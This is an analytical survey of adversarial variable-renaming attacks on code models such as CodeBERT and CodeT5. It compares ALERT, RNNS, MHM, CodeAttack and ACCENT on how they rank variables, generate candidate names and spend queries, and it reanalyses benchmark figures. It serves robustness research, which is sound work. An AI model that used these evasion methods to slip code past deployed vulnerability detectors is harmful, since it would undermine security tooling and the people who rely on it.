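The success rates of ALERT's greedy stage against CodeBERT range from below this threshold to above it. If all the programs were like the example, perfect ranking would save queries overall on vulnerability detection (49%), leave the total about the same on authorship attribution (30%), and add queries on clone detection (23%).

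For one vulnerable variable, the general formula is

$$p^* = \frac{2R}{K(V-1)},$$

where $R$ is the number of queries that the ranking needs and $K$ is again the number of candidates per variable. A larger candidate pool makes ranking more worthwhile. With 90 candidates instead of 30, the break-even rate in the example falls to about 10%. More variables help too, although less than one might expect, because the ranking also takes longer.

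The formula shows why RNNS can benefit from a score that takes so many queries to compute. In the example, with 30 candidates per variable, using 128 queries for ranking would always increase the total, since even a perfect order saves only 105. But RNNS tries up to 360 names for each variable. A random order would then waste 1,260 queries on average, and the break-even rate is again about 10%.

Real rankings are imperfect, and one that tends to put the vulnerable variable second saves only 75 candidate queries, which raises the break-even success rate in the original example to 43%. Ranking is also less useful on easy programs. If two variables are vulnerable instead of one, a random order reaches one of them after two failures on average, so the break-even rate is 53% even with a perfect ranking. Ranking therefore helps most when a program has many variables, few of them are vulnerable,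 and the attack still succeeds fairly often.

The calculation covers only the number of queries. A greedy attack without a query limit tries every variable if it needs to, so a poor order doesn't stop it from reaching the right one. The order can still affect success, because each renaming changes the program on which the attack tests the next set of names, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large effect. The order would matter more under a strict query limit. In the example, an attacker with only 100 queries could test just three variables in random order, and would often run out before reaching the right one.

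### A benchmark for the separate parts

Wen and colleagues built their benchmark, published in March 2025, so that a tester can change the parts of an attack separately.

The benchmark has three sources of replacement names. Two start with suggestions from a masked language model. One of these keeps the 30 names whose embeddings are closest to the old name's, as in ALERT, and the other keeps the 90 that change the embedding of the whole program least. The third generates random strings. The benchmark also has a random-search baseline and seven search algorithms, including greedy search, MHM and a genetic algorithm. Its versions of RNNS and PWWS (renamed PWVS, with a V for "variable") use the same replacement names as the other searches. Wen and colleagues ran the attacks on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 across four tasks, for a total of 12 victim models.

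Their query counts should be read with caution, because they are labelled as averages but run to tens of thousands where other papers report hundreds. For greedy search against CodeBERT on authorship attribution, the reported average is 46,172.48 queries. Zhang and colleagues report 682.57 queries per program for the whole of ALERT on the same task, against their own CodeBERT.

The benchmark's figures are most likely averages multiplied by 100, perhaps because a script formatted them as percentages. Wen and colleagues' CodeBERT classifies 109 authorship files correctly, and 46,172.48 is, to two decimal places, $100 \times 50{,}328 / 109$. The averages for the other seven searches in the same row also fit this pattern, each with a different whole number in place of 50,328, which would be very unlikely without the factor of 100. The fit also suggests that they divided by all 109 programs, although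 they define the query count in terms of successful attacks. These are inferences from the arithmetic, so it is safer to compare only ratios, in which any constant factor cancels out.

### What happened when only the order changed

To test the ranking, Wen and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the two best partly renamed programs at each step instead of one. They kept the replacement names fixed and went through the variables in five different orders. The results below are averaged over all tasks and models and are for names that the masked language model suggested and the benchmark filtered by similarity to the old name.

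| Order of variables | ASR | Queries relative to fixed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.88% | 1.17 |
| Mask, fixed | 46.10% | 1.00 |
| Preset names, fixed | 46.55% | 1.05 |
| Mask, recomputed | 46.67% | 1.25 |
| Preset names, recomputed | 47.39% | 3.68 |

Ranking variables by masking, in a fixed order, raised the success rate by 0.22 percentage points over a random order and used about 15% fewer queries. Wen and colleagues give one figure for each order, with no range over repeated shuffles, so such a small difference in success rate may be due to chance. Recomputing the scores with preset names gave the highest success rate, 1.29 points above the fixed mask order, but needed 3.7 times as many queries.

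The pattern was much the same with names chosen by their effect on the embedding of the whole program. A random order succeeded on 51.40% of programs, and a fixed mask order succeeded on 52.32% with 17% fewer queries. Recomputed preset names reached 53.44%, which is 2.04 points above the random order and the largest gap between average success rates in the ranking test.

Wen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the search algorithm, the names and the ranking all "highly affect" effectiveness and efficiency. For ranking, their results support the efficiency claim much better than the effectiveness claim.

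Even the 15% is probably too high for a greedy attack. After the first variable, a beam of two tests twice as many programs per variable as greedy search does, while a fixed ranking takes the same number of queries to compute, so a good order can save more under the beam. In the example with eight variables, at a success rate of 46.1%, a perfect mask ranking would save about 17% of all queries under a beam of two, but only about 9% under greedy search.

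### Differences between tasks

The savings varied by task. When the new names came from a masked model and were filtered by similarity to the old name, the fixed mask order used 19% fewer queries than a random order on clone detection, 15% fewer on authorship attribution, 13% fewer on problem classification, and 4% fewer on vulnerability detection. Vulnerability detection also had the highest success rates. Perhaps many of its functions have several variables that are vulnerable to renaming, so a random order soon reaches one. The C functions may also have fewer variables.

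On clone detection, the fixed mask order had the lowest success rate of the five orders, at 16.35% against 16.88% for random order. It also came last with the other masked-model names, at 12.42% against 12.95%. The differences are small but consistent with summed masking sometimes choosing the wrong variable, as it did with `flags`.

The 19% saving on clone detection is harder to explain. About five sixths of those attacks failed, and a better order can't shorten a failed attack that tries every candidate. The successful attacks may have been on long methods with many variables, where ranking saves the most. Or the benchmark's search may stop early in cases that the simple formula doesn't cover.

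In the benchmark, a fixed ranking with 16 preset names per variable uses only 5% more queries than masking on average, and slightly fewer on every task except clone detection, although it should need far more. Better choices may have offset some of the extra queries. Wen and colleagues don't give the number of preset names in their version, and it may be smaller than 16.

Recomputing the order with preset names produced one gain that is unlikely to be noise. On vulnerability detection, it succeeded on 64.86% of functions, compared with 62.21% for the fixed mask order. Each victim model classifies about 1,700 of the test functions correctly, so the gain is roughly 45 more successes per model. It was almost the same size with the other masked-model names, but the attack needed about three times as many queries. Some gaps on authorship attribution look larger, up to 4.2 points, but each point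 there represents only about one program per model.

### The same comparison under greedy search

In the benchmark's results for separate search algorithms, greedy search and RNNS use the same replacement names and differ mainly in how they rank the variables. Greedy search ranks them by masking each one, while RNNS ranks them by substituting preset names. Averaged over the 12 victim models, greedy search succeeded on 45.14% of programs and RNNS on 45.76%, but RNNS used about 6% more queries.

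Most of that difference comes from clone detection, where RNNS succeeded on 17.39% of pairs and greedy search on 15.16%. Against CodeT5 on that task, RNNS succeeded on 8.14% and greedy search on 4.29%, but RNNS also used nearly twice as many queries. Greedy search did slightly better on authorship attribution, and the two were nearly tied on problem classification. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RNNS beat ALERT by larger margins, 7 to 38 points on every victim model, so its variable ranking probably explains very little of that lead.

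PWVS, which recalculates its scores after each renaming, had an average success rate of 46.13%, one percentage point above greedy search, and used 26% more queries. The extra queries made almost no difference to the success rate against CodeBERT, which was the same for both attacks to two decimal places on three of the four tasks and differed by 0.05 points on the fourth.

### Why order matters more in text

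Ranking can make a much bigger difference in attacks on text. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, using synonyms from the HowNet dictionary. Their search succeeded 92.3% of the time when it ranked the words and 72.3% when it took them in random order. This 20-point gap is roughly ten times the largest average gap in Wen and colleagues' test.

The difference probably comes from the limits on how much a text may change. Yoo and colleagues required each altered review to stay close to the original by an automatic measure of similarity, so an attack that starts with unimportant words can reach the limit before it changes the words that matter. ALERT's greedy stage has no such limit, because a legal renaming preserves the program's behaviour however many variables change. A bad early choice wastes queries but doesn't rule out later renamings.

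In attacks on text, the gap in success rate between ranked and random order depends heavily on the setting. With synonyms from WordNet on the same reviews, it shrank to 1.4 points (55.3% against 53.9%), and random order used about half as many queries. On short film reviews with a stricter set of synonyms, the success rates were 17.8% and 17.6%, and ranking used 28 queries per review against 12 for random order. Yoo and colleagues also found that the initial ranking queries were not worthwhile on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, where other searches used their queries more efficiently. There was little to gain from sorting so few words, and many functions have even fewer variables than a sentence has words.

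Some comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking because they change something else at the same time. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), another study of attacks on text, includes a baseline that shuffles the words but also picks their replacements at random. If this baseline does worse than a ranked attack, either change could be responsible. Yang and colleagues' comparison of ALERT with MHM-NS has the same problem.

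### Fewer renamed variables?

Yang and colleagues also expected ranking to produce more natural programs with fewer renamed variables, but Wen and colleagues' ranking test does not measure this.

Zhang and colleagues' counts of renamed variables in successful attacks offer little evidence that ranking reduces the number of variables renamed. Against CodeBERT, ALERT, which ranks variables by importance, renamed 5.65 on average, while MHM, which picks them at random, renamed 5.63. ALERT renamed more than MHM against GraphCodeBERT (6.02 against 5.38) and CodeT5 (6.29 against 5.18). RNNS renamed only about 3.6.

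This test is also confounded. ALERT's figures include programs that needed its genetic algorithm, which can change many variables at once. MHM's long, strange names may mislead a model with fewer changes, and each attack succeeded on a different set of programs. Still, ALERT had no advantage here, and it should have had some if ranking greatly reduced the number of renamed variables.

### Saving queries on candidates instead

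Attacks spend most of their queries testing candidate names, so reducing those tests can save more queries than changing the order of the variables. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) present AdvSel, which keeps the attacks' own search but filters the renamed programs before the victim model processes them in full. AdvSel first uses the victim's early layers to estimate how much a renaming shifts the model's attention (the weight it gives to different tokens). A second component predicts whether the shift leads towards a wrong label. AdvSel then submits only the promising programs for a full query.

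Sun and colleagues applied AdvSel to ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random, an attack that ranks names using an unknown marker and then replaces the important ones at random. AdvSel reduced queries by 35% to 43%, and success rates fell by less than one percentage point. That reduction is more than twice what Wen and colleagues' fixed mask order achieved over a random order, although the two studies used different attacks and models.

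The time saving was smaller, about 21%, because running the early layers and the filters also takes time. AdvSel also needs the victim model's attention weights, so an attacker with only score-based black-box access can rank variables but cannot use this filter.

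## How do masked-token prediction and embedding similarity supply new names?

A greedy attack keeps the best name it tries, so its list of candidates limits how well it can do. No attacker can test every legal name, and most would look unnatural in any given program. To narrow the choice, ALERT uses a masked language model to propose names that fit the surrounding code, then keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the old name's.

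### From `index2dict` to a list of candidates

Yang and colleagues explain the procedure with the name `index2dict`. Suppose it occurs in this short Python program. (The program is invented, and so are the replacement names and similarity values that go with it.)

```python
index2dict = {}
for i, row in enumerate(rows):
    index2dict[i] = dict(row)
```

The tokenizer first splits the name into `index`, `2` and `dict`. For each piece, ALERT uses the masked language model to predict the most probable replacements in that position. These might be `key`, `id` and `row` for `index`, `to` and `_` for `2`, and `map` and `list` for `dict`.

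ALERT then joins one replacement for each piece into a whole name, such as `id_map` or `rowtolist`. The model often predicts the original piece too, so `key2dict` is presumably also possible. With $j$ options for each of $m$ pieces, there are $j^m$ combinations, so even ten options for each of three pieces would give 1,000 names. Yang and colleagues generate 60 names for each occurrence of a variable, but they don't explain how they choose those 60.

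The next step ranks the new names by similarity to the old one. The pretrained model reads the program with a candidate in place and produces a *contextual embedding* for each piece, a vector that depends on the surrounding code as well as on the piece itself. ALERT joins the vectors of the three pieces end to end into one long vector $e'$, does the same for the original name to get $e$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

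$$\cos(e, e') = \frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert e' \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. If the vectors for all the pieces have the same length, the formula reduces to the average of the cosines for the separate pieces:

$$\cos(e, e') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(e_i, e'_i).$$

This favours names that keep most of the old pieces. Suppose `key` has a cosine of 0.4 with `index`, while each piece of `id_map` has a cosine of 0.7 with the piece it replaces. Then `key2dict` scores about $(0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8$ and `id_map` scores 0.7, so `key2dict` ranks higher even though its one new piece is a poor match. (The unchanged pieces would actually score slightly below 1, because their context has changed.) Long compound names therefore tend to get small edits, while any replacement for a one-piece name such as `buffer` changes the whole name.

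ALERT keeps the 30 highest-ranking names and repeats the process for the second occurrence of `index2dict`. The program stores a row there instead of creating an empty dictionary, so the model may predict different names. The attack then merges the two lists and removes duplicates, language keywords and invalid names. For example, if the model predicted `0` for `index`, the result could be `02dict`, which is invalid in Python because it starts with a digit. Because this check comes after the cut to 30, invalid names can take places in the top 30 that valid ones would have filled.

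ALERT replaces each piece of a name with exactly one other piece, so it never proposes a much longer name for a short variable. It could not rename `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which MHM did. The input therefore stays nearly the same length, although the victim's tokenizer may split the joined name in different places.

### Natural names and missed names

The prediction stage removes names that nobody would expect at that point in the code, and the similarity stage removes names that fit the code but mean something different from the original. For example, a loop counter could plausibly be called `total` in many programs, but the name would puzzle a reader. `queue` passes both tests as a replacement for `buffer`, since both hold data until something needs it. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found that names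 predicted from context gave the highest-quality adversarial examples of the sources compared.

But the similarity filter also hinders the attack. It measures distance with the same pretrained model that the developer fine-tuned to make the victim. If that model gives two names nearly the same vector, the victim probably treats them alike, so swapping them should barely change its answer. Names that would change the answer are more likely to be far from the original, where the filter removes them. For example, if `data` lowers the victim's confidence from 0.91 to 0.80 and `secret` would lower it to 0.40, the attack needs `secret`, but the filter may keep only `data`.

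This tendency has exceptions because fine-tuning changes the model. Two names that were close together after pretraining may be far apart after the model learns to detect vulnerabilities, especially if one of them was common in vulnerable training functions. The `buffer` to `queue` example shows that a similar name can be enough for an attack to succeed. Still, if ALERT fails on a program, a legal renaming that it never considered may work.

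The prediction stage has a less obvious bias towards the old name. ALERT handles one occurrence at a time, so `index2dict` remains elsewhere in the model's input when it predicts a replacement, and the model learned to use such clues in pretraining. Hiding every occurrence at once would force the model to rely on what the variable does, and would probably produce a more varied list.

### Knowing the victim's ancestor

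Yang and colleagues call ALERT a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows only the victim's inputs and outputs. But they also write that it uses the pretrained models from which the victims were fine-tuned, so an attacker who sets it up this way has to know or guess that the victim started as CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. ALERT uses no gradients or weights from the fine-tuned victim, so it would be more accurate to call it a score-based black-box attack that assumes knowledge of the model the victim was fine-tuned from.

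That extra knowledge can be valuable. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a survey, describes CodeTAE, an attack in which the attacker has only the public pretrained encoder and knows nothing about the victim's task or training data. CodeTAE generates substitute names with a genetic algorithm and makes other changes to the code, and its success rates range from 30% to 80%. An attacker who has both the encoder and the victim's probabilities therefore has much more information than a true outsider would.

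It's less clear how much a search like ALERT's depends on the name generator being closely related to the victim model. Wen and colleagues' benchmark uses CodeBERT's masked language model to generate names, then tests them on both CodeBERT and CodeT5, which has a different architecture and was pretrained separately. Greedy search with these names succeeded on an average of 54.56% of programs against CodeT5 and 40.42% against CodeBERT, so the attack can work without a closely related generator. Such a generator may still help, though, because the CodeT5 models were easier to fool in general. Random search with random strings succeeded on 41.81% of programs against CodeT5 and only 16.03% against CodeBERT.

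Jha and Reddy (2023) also generated all their replacements with CodeBERT in *CodeAttack*, but found the opposite order. On C#-to-Java translation, their attack succeeded on 97.7% of inputs against CodeBERT and 89.3% against CodeT5. On PHP code summarization, the figures were 88.32% and 82.8%. CodeBERT may have been more vulnerable because the replacement names came from the same pretrained model, but Jha and Reddy suggest that CodeT5's pretraining on identifiers made it less sensitive to changes in them. A cleaner test would attack each victim model twice, once with names from the pretrained model it derives from and once with names from an unrelated model.

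The code for CodeBERT-Attack seems to match the name generator even more closely to the victim. In *main_attack.py*, DrLC (2020) loads a masked language model and a victim classifier from separate files, and the default file paths suggest that both were trained on the same collection of programming-contest solutions. If so, the generator has learned which names are common in the kind of program that the victim classifies. An outside attacker would rarely have such a model, but a developer testing their own classifier could easily train one.

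### New suggestions after every renaming

ALERT builds its candidate lists from the original program before searching them, whereas CodeBERT-Attack generates new candidates after each change. In each round, CodeBERT-Attack selects up to five variables whose names most affect the victim model's prediction. The masked language model generates up to ten names for each, and the attack queries the victim with all the resulting programs, at most 50. If none of them changes the label, the attack keeps the renaming that lowers the victim's confidence most, if any does, and starts another round. It runs for at most 20 rounds.

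This lets the names adapt to one another. Once `src` has become `input`, a model that sees the new name may propose `output` for `dst`, which it might not have done before. It is hard to say whether this makes the attack more successful, because CodeBERT-Attack also searches differently from ALERT. It compares candidates for several variables at once, and its main loop can rename the same variable more than once.

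CodeBERT-Attack also seems to use a different standard, ranking names by how well they fit the context. DrLC passes the generator a cross-entropy loss, which masked language models minimise in training, and no measure of similarity to the old name. If so, a name could fit the program well and still describe the variable badly, like `total` for a loop counter.

### Neighbours that ignore the program

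*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) introduced ACCENT, an attack on models that write comments for code. ACCENT takes candidate names from the dataset and compares them using word2vec embeddings, without a masked language model. Word2vec is older and much simpler than a transformer. Its skip-gram version, which ACCENT uses, trains each name's vector to predict the tokens that appear near that name, so names used in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. For each variable, ACCENT takes the five names whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of the current name, and it replaces every occurrence of the old name together.

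Each name has one vector, whatever program it appears in, so a variable called `table` gets the same five candidates in a database query as in code that draws a web page. ALERT, by contrast, can rank `relation` higher in the query and `grid` higher in the web page code. Names with similar vectors can also differ in meaning. `min` and `max` may be close neighbours because they appear in much the same kinds of code, but a programmer would never swap them.

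ACCENT changes single-letter names at random, presumably because a name like `i` or `x` has so many uses that its embedding neighbours mean little. It also renames methods, although other code may still call them by their old names. Renaming methods makes the attack's results harder to interpret, because a comment generator can reasonably rely on a method's name. If `readFile` becomes `writeFile`, a comment about writing is wrong, but a human who trusted the name could make the same mistake.

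When Du and colleagues compared ACCENT with other attacks, they raised its number of candidates from 5 to 30 and removed its limit on how many names it could change. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant they tested a stronger version of ACCENT than the original.

ACCENT doesn't need access to the pretrained model the victim was built from. Its vectors come from a separate model trained on code, so the victim doesn't necessarily treat two names alike when their vectors are close. ACCENT's similarity filter may therefore discard fewer useful names than ALERT's does, although no test here isolates that effect. The attacker does need a suitable collection of programs, and using the victim's training data for this would also require inside knowledge.

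### Comparing names or whole programs

Wen and colleagues call ALERT's kind of filter *token-based*. Their alternative, the *code-based* filter, gives priority to names that barely change the model's representation of the whole program, even if the new name is very different from the old one.

In one example, a C function has a parameter called `pic`. Greedy search changed it to `pc` with token-based candidates and to `pics` with code-based candidates. A search through random strings produced `IXSfZ`.

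The filters can rank the same two names differently, as the following example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose `pic` has the vector $(1, 0)$, the vectors of all the other tokens add up to $(0, 2)$, and the embedding of the program is the sum, $(1, 2)$.

| Candidate | Vector of the name | Cosine with `pic` | Vector of the program | Cosine with the original program |
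|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pc` | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | (0.8, 2.6) | 0.986 |
| `pics` | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.000 |

The token-based filter ranks `pc` higher because its vector is closer to that of `pic`. The code-based filter ranks `pics` higher because $(0.6, 1.2)$ points in the same direction as $(1, 2)$, and cosine similarity ignores length. The code-based ranking depends on how the change in the name combines with the rest of the program.

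The filters can differ more in a transformer than in this example, which keeps the other tokens' vectors fixed. In a transformer, changing one name alters the contextual embeddings of the tokens around it. A new name may be very close to the old one and still disturb the embeddings of the rest of the program, which only the code-based filter will detect.

Program length also matters. If the other tokens in the example added up to $(0, 200)$, both candidates would have a cosine above 0.99999 with the original program, and `pc` would score slightly higher. Tiny differences would then decide the order. A filter that keeps a fixed number of top candidates would still remove the rest, but one that accepts every candidate above a fixed threshold might accept nearly all of them.

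Code-based names usually succeed more often than token-based ones. This is surprising because the victim's classifier uses a summary of the whole program, and the code-based filter selects for names that leave a similar summary unchanged. One possible reason is that the code-based filter gives greedy search more names to choose from. It keeps 90 names per variable instead of 30, and it picks them from up to 500 suggestions instead of 60, so they can come from much further down the model's list of predictions. A comparison of the filters alone would start both from the same 500 suggestions and keep the same number of names.

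### When the replacement is more than a renaming

Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack also gets its replacements from a masked language model, but it can replace other tokens besides variables. It masks each token in turn and ranks the tokens by how much this changes the victim's output. For a high-ranking token, it takes CodeBERT's 50 most probable predictions and filters them with two rules. The replacement must belong to the same class as the original, so an identifier can only become another identifier, a keyword another keyword, and a number or string another value. It may also have one operator more or fewer than the original. Operators here include brackets and semicolons as well as arithmetic signs, and Jha and Reddy compare such a change to a typing error.

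The attack must also change no more than 40% of the program's tokens and keep the cosine similarity between the full original and changed programs at 0.5 or higher.

None of these rules guarantees that the program still does the same thing. Changing a number or an operator can alter the result. Even replacing one identifier with another can do so, because the published algorithm replaces a token at a single position. For example, the loop in the C function `count_set` lowers `len` by one on each pass and ends when it reaches zero. If the attack changed only `len--` to `total--`, the replacement would satisfy the class rule and the code would compile, but `len` would never reach zero, so the loop would not end as intended.

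In one example from *CodeAttack* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the attack changes the parameter `byte b` of a C# method called `WriteByte` to `bytes b`. C# has a built-in type called `byte` but not `bytes`, so the method won't compile unless the program defines a `bytes` type.

Jha and Reddy don't claim that their attack always preserves a program's behaviour. They argue that code models process programs much as people read them, through names and comments, without executing them. Three annotators checked a sample of the attack's output and judged the syntax correct in 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76.19% of the Python programs. Even the programs that passed may behave differently from the originals, since correct syntax is a much weaker condition than unchanged behaviour.

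In CodeAttack's translation task, an attack succeeds when the model's output becomes less similar to a reference translation of the original program. But if the attack has changed the program, a faithful translation should change too. A model that correctly carried `bytes` over into Java would score lower against a reference that has `byte`. CodeAttack is therefore useful for measuring how sensitive a model is to small edits, but its high success rates can't show that a model gives different answers to equivalent programs.

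The version of CodeAttack in Wen and colleagues' benchmark doesn't have this problem. It is only a search method and uses the benchmark's candidate names for variables. It also has a similarity threshold of 0.5 and a stricter limit of 0.1 on the amount of change. The two papers' results for "CodeAttack" therefore come from different attacks.

### The work that query counts leave out

Generating and filtering names doesn't add to the query count, but it can take more computation than the queries do, especially when the generator is as large as the victim model.

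ALERT's greedy stage needs at most 102 queries for the three variables of `count_set`. To generate the names, ALERT predicts replacements for each of the variables' 11 occurrences, then computes contextual embeddings for 60 candidates per occurrence. If each candidate needs its own pass through the pretrained model, this takes $11 + 11 \times 60 = 671$ passes, more than six times the maximum number of queries.

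Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that querying the victim model took most of the time in their experiments. They may have generated the names once and reused them, since ALERT and MHM-NS used the same candidates, or their code may include shortcuts they don't describe. ALERT's genetic algorithm also adds many queries on programs where the greedy stage fails.

The code-based filter needs even more computation. With up to 500 candidates per variable, the generator may have to encode 1,500 versions of `count_set` to choose the 270 names that the search can use. The token-based filter in the same benchmark would compare 180 candidates and keep 90. Wen and colleagues call the difference in efficiency between the two negligible, but they base this on query counts, which exclude the encoding.

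CodeBERT-Attack repeats its generation step for up to five variables in each of up to 20 rounds, so a long attack could run it 100 times. Its script reports the average time of a successful attack, including this step, instead of the number of queries. That average depends on the hardware and excludes failed attacks.

CodeAttack gets 50 suggestions for a token from the masked language model's predictions at that position, then has to check the similarity of the changed programs. ACCENT does most of its computation before the attack, when it trains the word2vec vectors and a separate recurrent network that helps judge which names matter. It can then find the five nearest names for a variable just by comparing stored vectors, which takes far less computation than running a transformer.

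Whether this hidden computation matters depends on who runs the attack. An outsider's queries to a remote service may cost money, run into rate limits or attract attention, while local computation does none of these things. A developer testing their own model runs both the queries and the generator on the same machine, so an attack with few queries and a computationally heavy generator may be the slower choice.

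## How does nearest-neighbour search choose names from a large pool?

A longer list of candidate names is more likely to include one that works, but a greedy attack has to query the victim model about every name on it. With 10,000 names, that could mean 10,000 queries for a single variable. RNNS uses the results for names it has already tried to decide which part of the list to try next, and it tests at most 360 names per variable, however long the list is.

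Zhang and colleagues designed RNNS because they thought earlier attacks chose from too few names. By their count, ALERT uses 60 names for each variable, and MHM uses 1,500 words from a fixed dictionary. Testing more names would take more queries, so they asked whether an attacker could predict a name's effect without testing it.

### A pool of real names

RNNS uses names written by programmers instead of names generated by a language model. Zhang and colleagues collect every variable name in the task's dataset and remove duplicates. An encoder then splits each name into sub-tokens, computes a vector for each sub-token, and averages them into one vector for the name. As in ACCENT, a name's vector is the same in every program, so the attack can store the vectors and find a name's neighbours without any queries. Averaging also lets the attack compare names with different numbers of sub-tokens,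 which ALERT can't do because it joins the vectors end to end.

The encoder is separate from the victim model, so an attacker needs no access to the fine-tuned victim's weights. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder to predict hidden tokens in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions. *RNNS* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same paper, identifies it as the pretrained CodeBERT. When the victim is a CodeBERT model, it was therefore fine-tuned from the same model that the attacker uses as the encoder.

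The size of the pool depends on the task. The authorship dataset has only 660 Python files, while C1000, a set of contest solutions in C, has 500,000 programs. Taking names from the task's own data may also give the attack an advantage that an outsider without that data wouldn't have. For example, the authorship pool includes names used by each of the 66 programmers, and the victim model may have learned to associate some of them with someone other than the file's true author.

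### Choosing the next 60 names

RNNS works on one variable at a time, in rounds. In each round it picks a *search point* in the space of name vectors and queries the victim about the 60 names nearest to that point. The assumption is that names with similar vectors have similar effects on the victim. If changing `buf` to `data` lowered the victim's confidence, a name slightly further in the same direction might lower it more.

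Let $c_t$ be the best name after round $t$, with $c_0$ the original name, and let $E(c)$ be the vector for a name $c$. The latest step is

$$\Delta_t = E(c_t) - E(c_{t-1}).$$

RNNS combines this with earlier steps to get a smoothed step,

$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_t, \qquad s_0 = 0,$$

and adds the result to the vector of the current best name to get the next search point:

$$q_{t+1} = E(c_t) + s_t.$$

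Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the latest step has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The smoothing keeps one odd result from completely changing the search direction. The first round has no previous steps, so the search point is the vector of the original name.

A candidate's cosine similarity with the original name must be above 0.85, and its length must differ by fewer than four characters. A replacement for `buffer`, for example, must have between three and nine characters. The attack compares each candidate with the original name rather than the best replacement found so far, so a series of small changes cannot lead to a name far from the original.

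Here is one update with invented two-dimensional vectors. The original name `buf` is at $(1, 0)$, and the best name in the first round is `data`, at $(0.96, 0.28)$. The step is $(-0.04, 0.28)$, and a fifth of it is $(-0.008, 0.056)$. Adding that to the vector for `data` gives a search point of $(0.952, 0.336)$. Two names that the attack has not tried compare as follows:

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with `buf` | Cosine with `data` | Cosine with search point |
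|---|---|---|---|---|
| `block` | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| `queue` | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.993 |

Both `block` and `queue` are within the limits. A search around `data` would rank `block` first, although it lies back towards `buf`. The actual search point is further from `buf`, so `queue` comes first. In a real attack, both names might well be among the 60 nearest, and the step would change only which names near the edge of that group the attack tests.

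If `queue` then lowered the confidence further, the next search point would be about $(0.882, 0.517)$. Its cosine with `buf` would be 0.863, so the search would be close to the limit of 0.85 after two updates.

### From 360 queries per variable to a few hundred per program

RNNS runs at most six rounds of 60 names, which gives the maximum of 360 queries per variable. Its variance ranking adds 16 more. For a program with $V$ variables, and one query for the original program, the total is

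$$Q \le 1 + 16V + 360V = 1 + 376V.$$

That comes to 1,129 queries for the three variables of `count_set`, compared with at most 102 for the greedy search in the earlier example. RNNS makes it practical to search a large pool, but attacking each variable doesn't take fewer queries than it would with a short list.

The reported query counts are much lower than this maximum. Successful attacks on CodeT5's vulnerability detector renamed 2.51 variables on average. If every variable before the last had taken all 360 queries, those variables alone would have used about 540 queries per successful attack, but the average over all attacks was 344.

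A stopping rule in the preprint probably explains much of the difference. The preprint's attack moves to the next variable as soon as a round fails to lower the model's confidence. The published pseudocode has no such rule, so following it exactly could waste queries. If none of the first 60 names helped, the best name would still be the original, so the search point would not move and the attack would query the same 60 names five more times.

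The two versions also start the search differently. The preprint picks the first 60 names at random from those within the limits, instead of taking the nearest to the original, and it applies the first step in full instead of cutting it to a fifth. In the example, that would put the second search point at $(0.92, 0.56)$, almost at the similarity limit. Both versions report identical results for RNNS, so at least one description must differ from the program that produced them.

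### Results on 18 victim models

Zhang and colleagues compared RNNS with ALERT and the original MHM on six datasets. Python800 and C1000 are problem-classification sets like Java250, but with programs in Python and C. For each dataset, they attacked a CodeBERT, a GraphCodeBERT and a CodeT5 model. They ran each experiment at least three times and reported the median. The table gives the success rate and the number of queries for each dataset, averaged over the three models.

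| Dataset | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 22.8%, 1,994 | 29.3%, 844 | 42.5%, 895 |
| Vulnerability detection | 67.7%, 807 | 70.7%, 582 | 80.1%, 446 |
| Authorship attribution | 52.9%, 996 | 69.1%, 708 | 75.2%, 899 |
| Java250 | 49.8%, 1,058 | 50.2%, 1,005 | 70.4%, 906 |
| Python800 | 54.3%, 623 | 49.3%, 988 | 72.8%, 636 |
| C1000 | 51.3%, 645 | 47.4%, 615 | 68.1%, 623 |
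| Average | 49.8%, 1,021 | 52.7%, 790 | 68.2%, 734 |

RNNS had the highest success rate against all 18 models. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, for example, it succeeded on 69.18% of functions with 588 queries, compared with 52.29% and 1,080 queries for ALERT. Its lead over the better of the other two attacks varied widely. On clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, it succeeded on 41.28% of pairs, compared with 10.40% for ALERT and 9.58% for MHM. On the same task with CodeT5, it beat MHM by less than one percentage point.

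The results for queries are more mixed. RNNS used the fewest on eight of the 18 models, MHM on six and ALERT on four. RNNS came within one query of the lowest count on two of the ten models where it didn't use the fewest. But when GraphCodeBERT was the clone detector, RNNS used 1,122 queries and MHM used 491, so some of RNNS's success there may have come from searching for longer.

RNNS had both a higher success rate and a lower query count than ALERT on 13 of the 18 models, which suggests that its high success rates don't come from large query counts. Zhang and colleagues argue for the same conclusion on the grounds that the models that took the most queries were not the ones RNNS fooled most often. That comparison is less informative because an attack on an easily fooled model finishes early, so success rates and query counts would move in opposite directions even if extra queries helped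 on every program.

The three attacks also have different aims. ALERT trades some success for natural names, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, while RNNS and MHM are designed mainly for success. Zhang and colleagues tuned RNNS's settings on the vulnerability dataset, which may have helped it on that task. But its lead over ALERT was larger on several other tasks, so tuning is unlikely to explain much of it.

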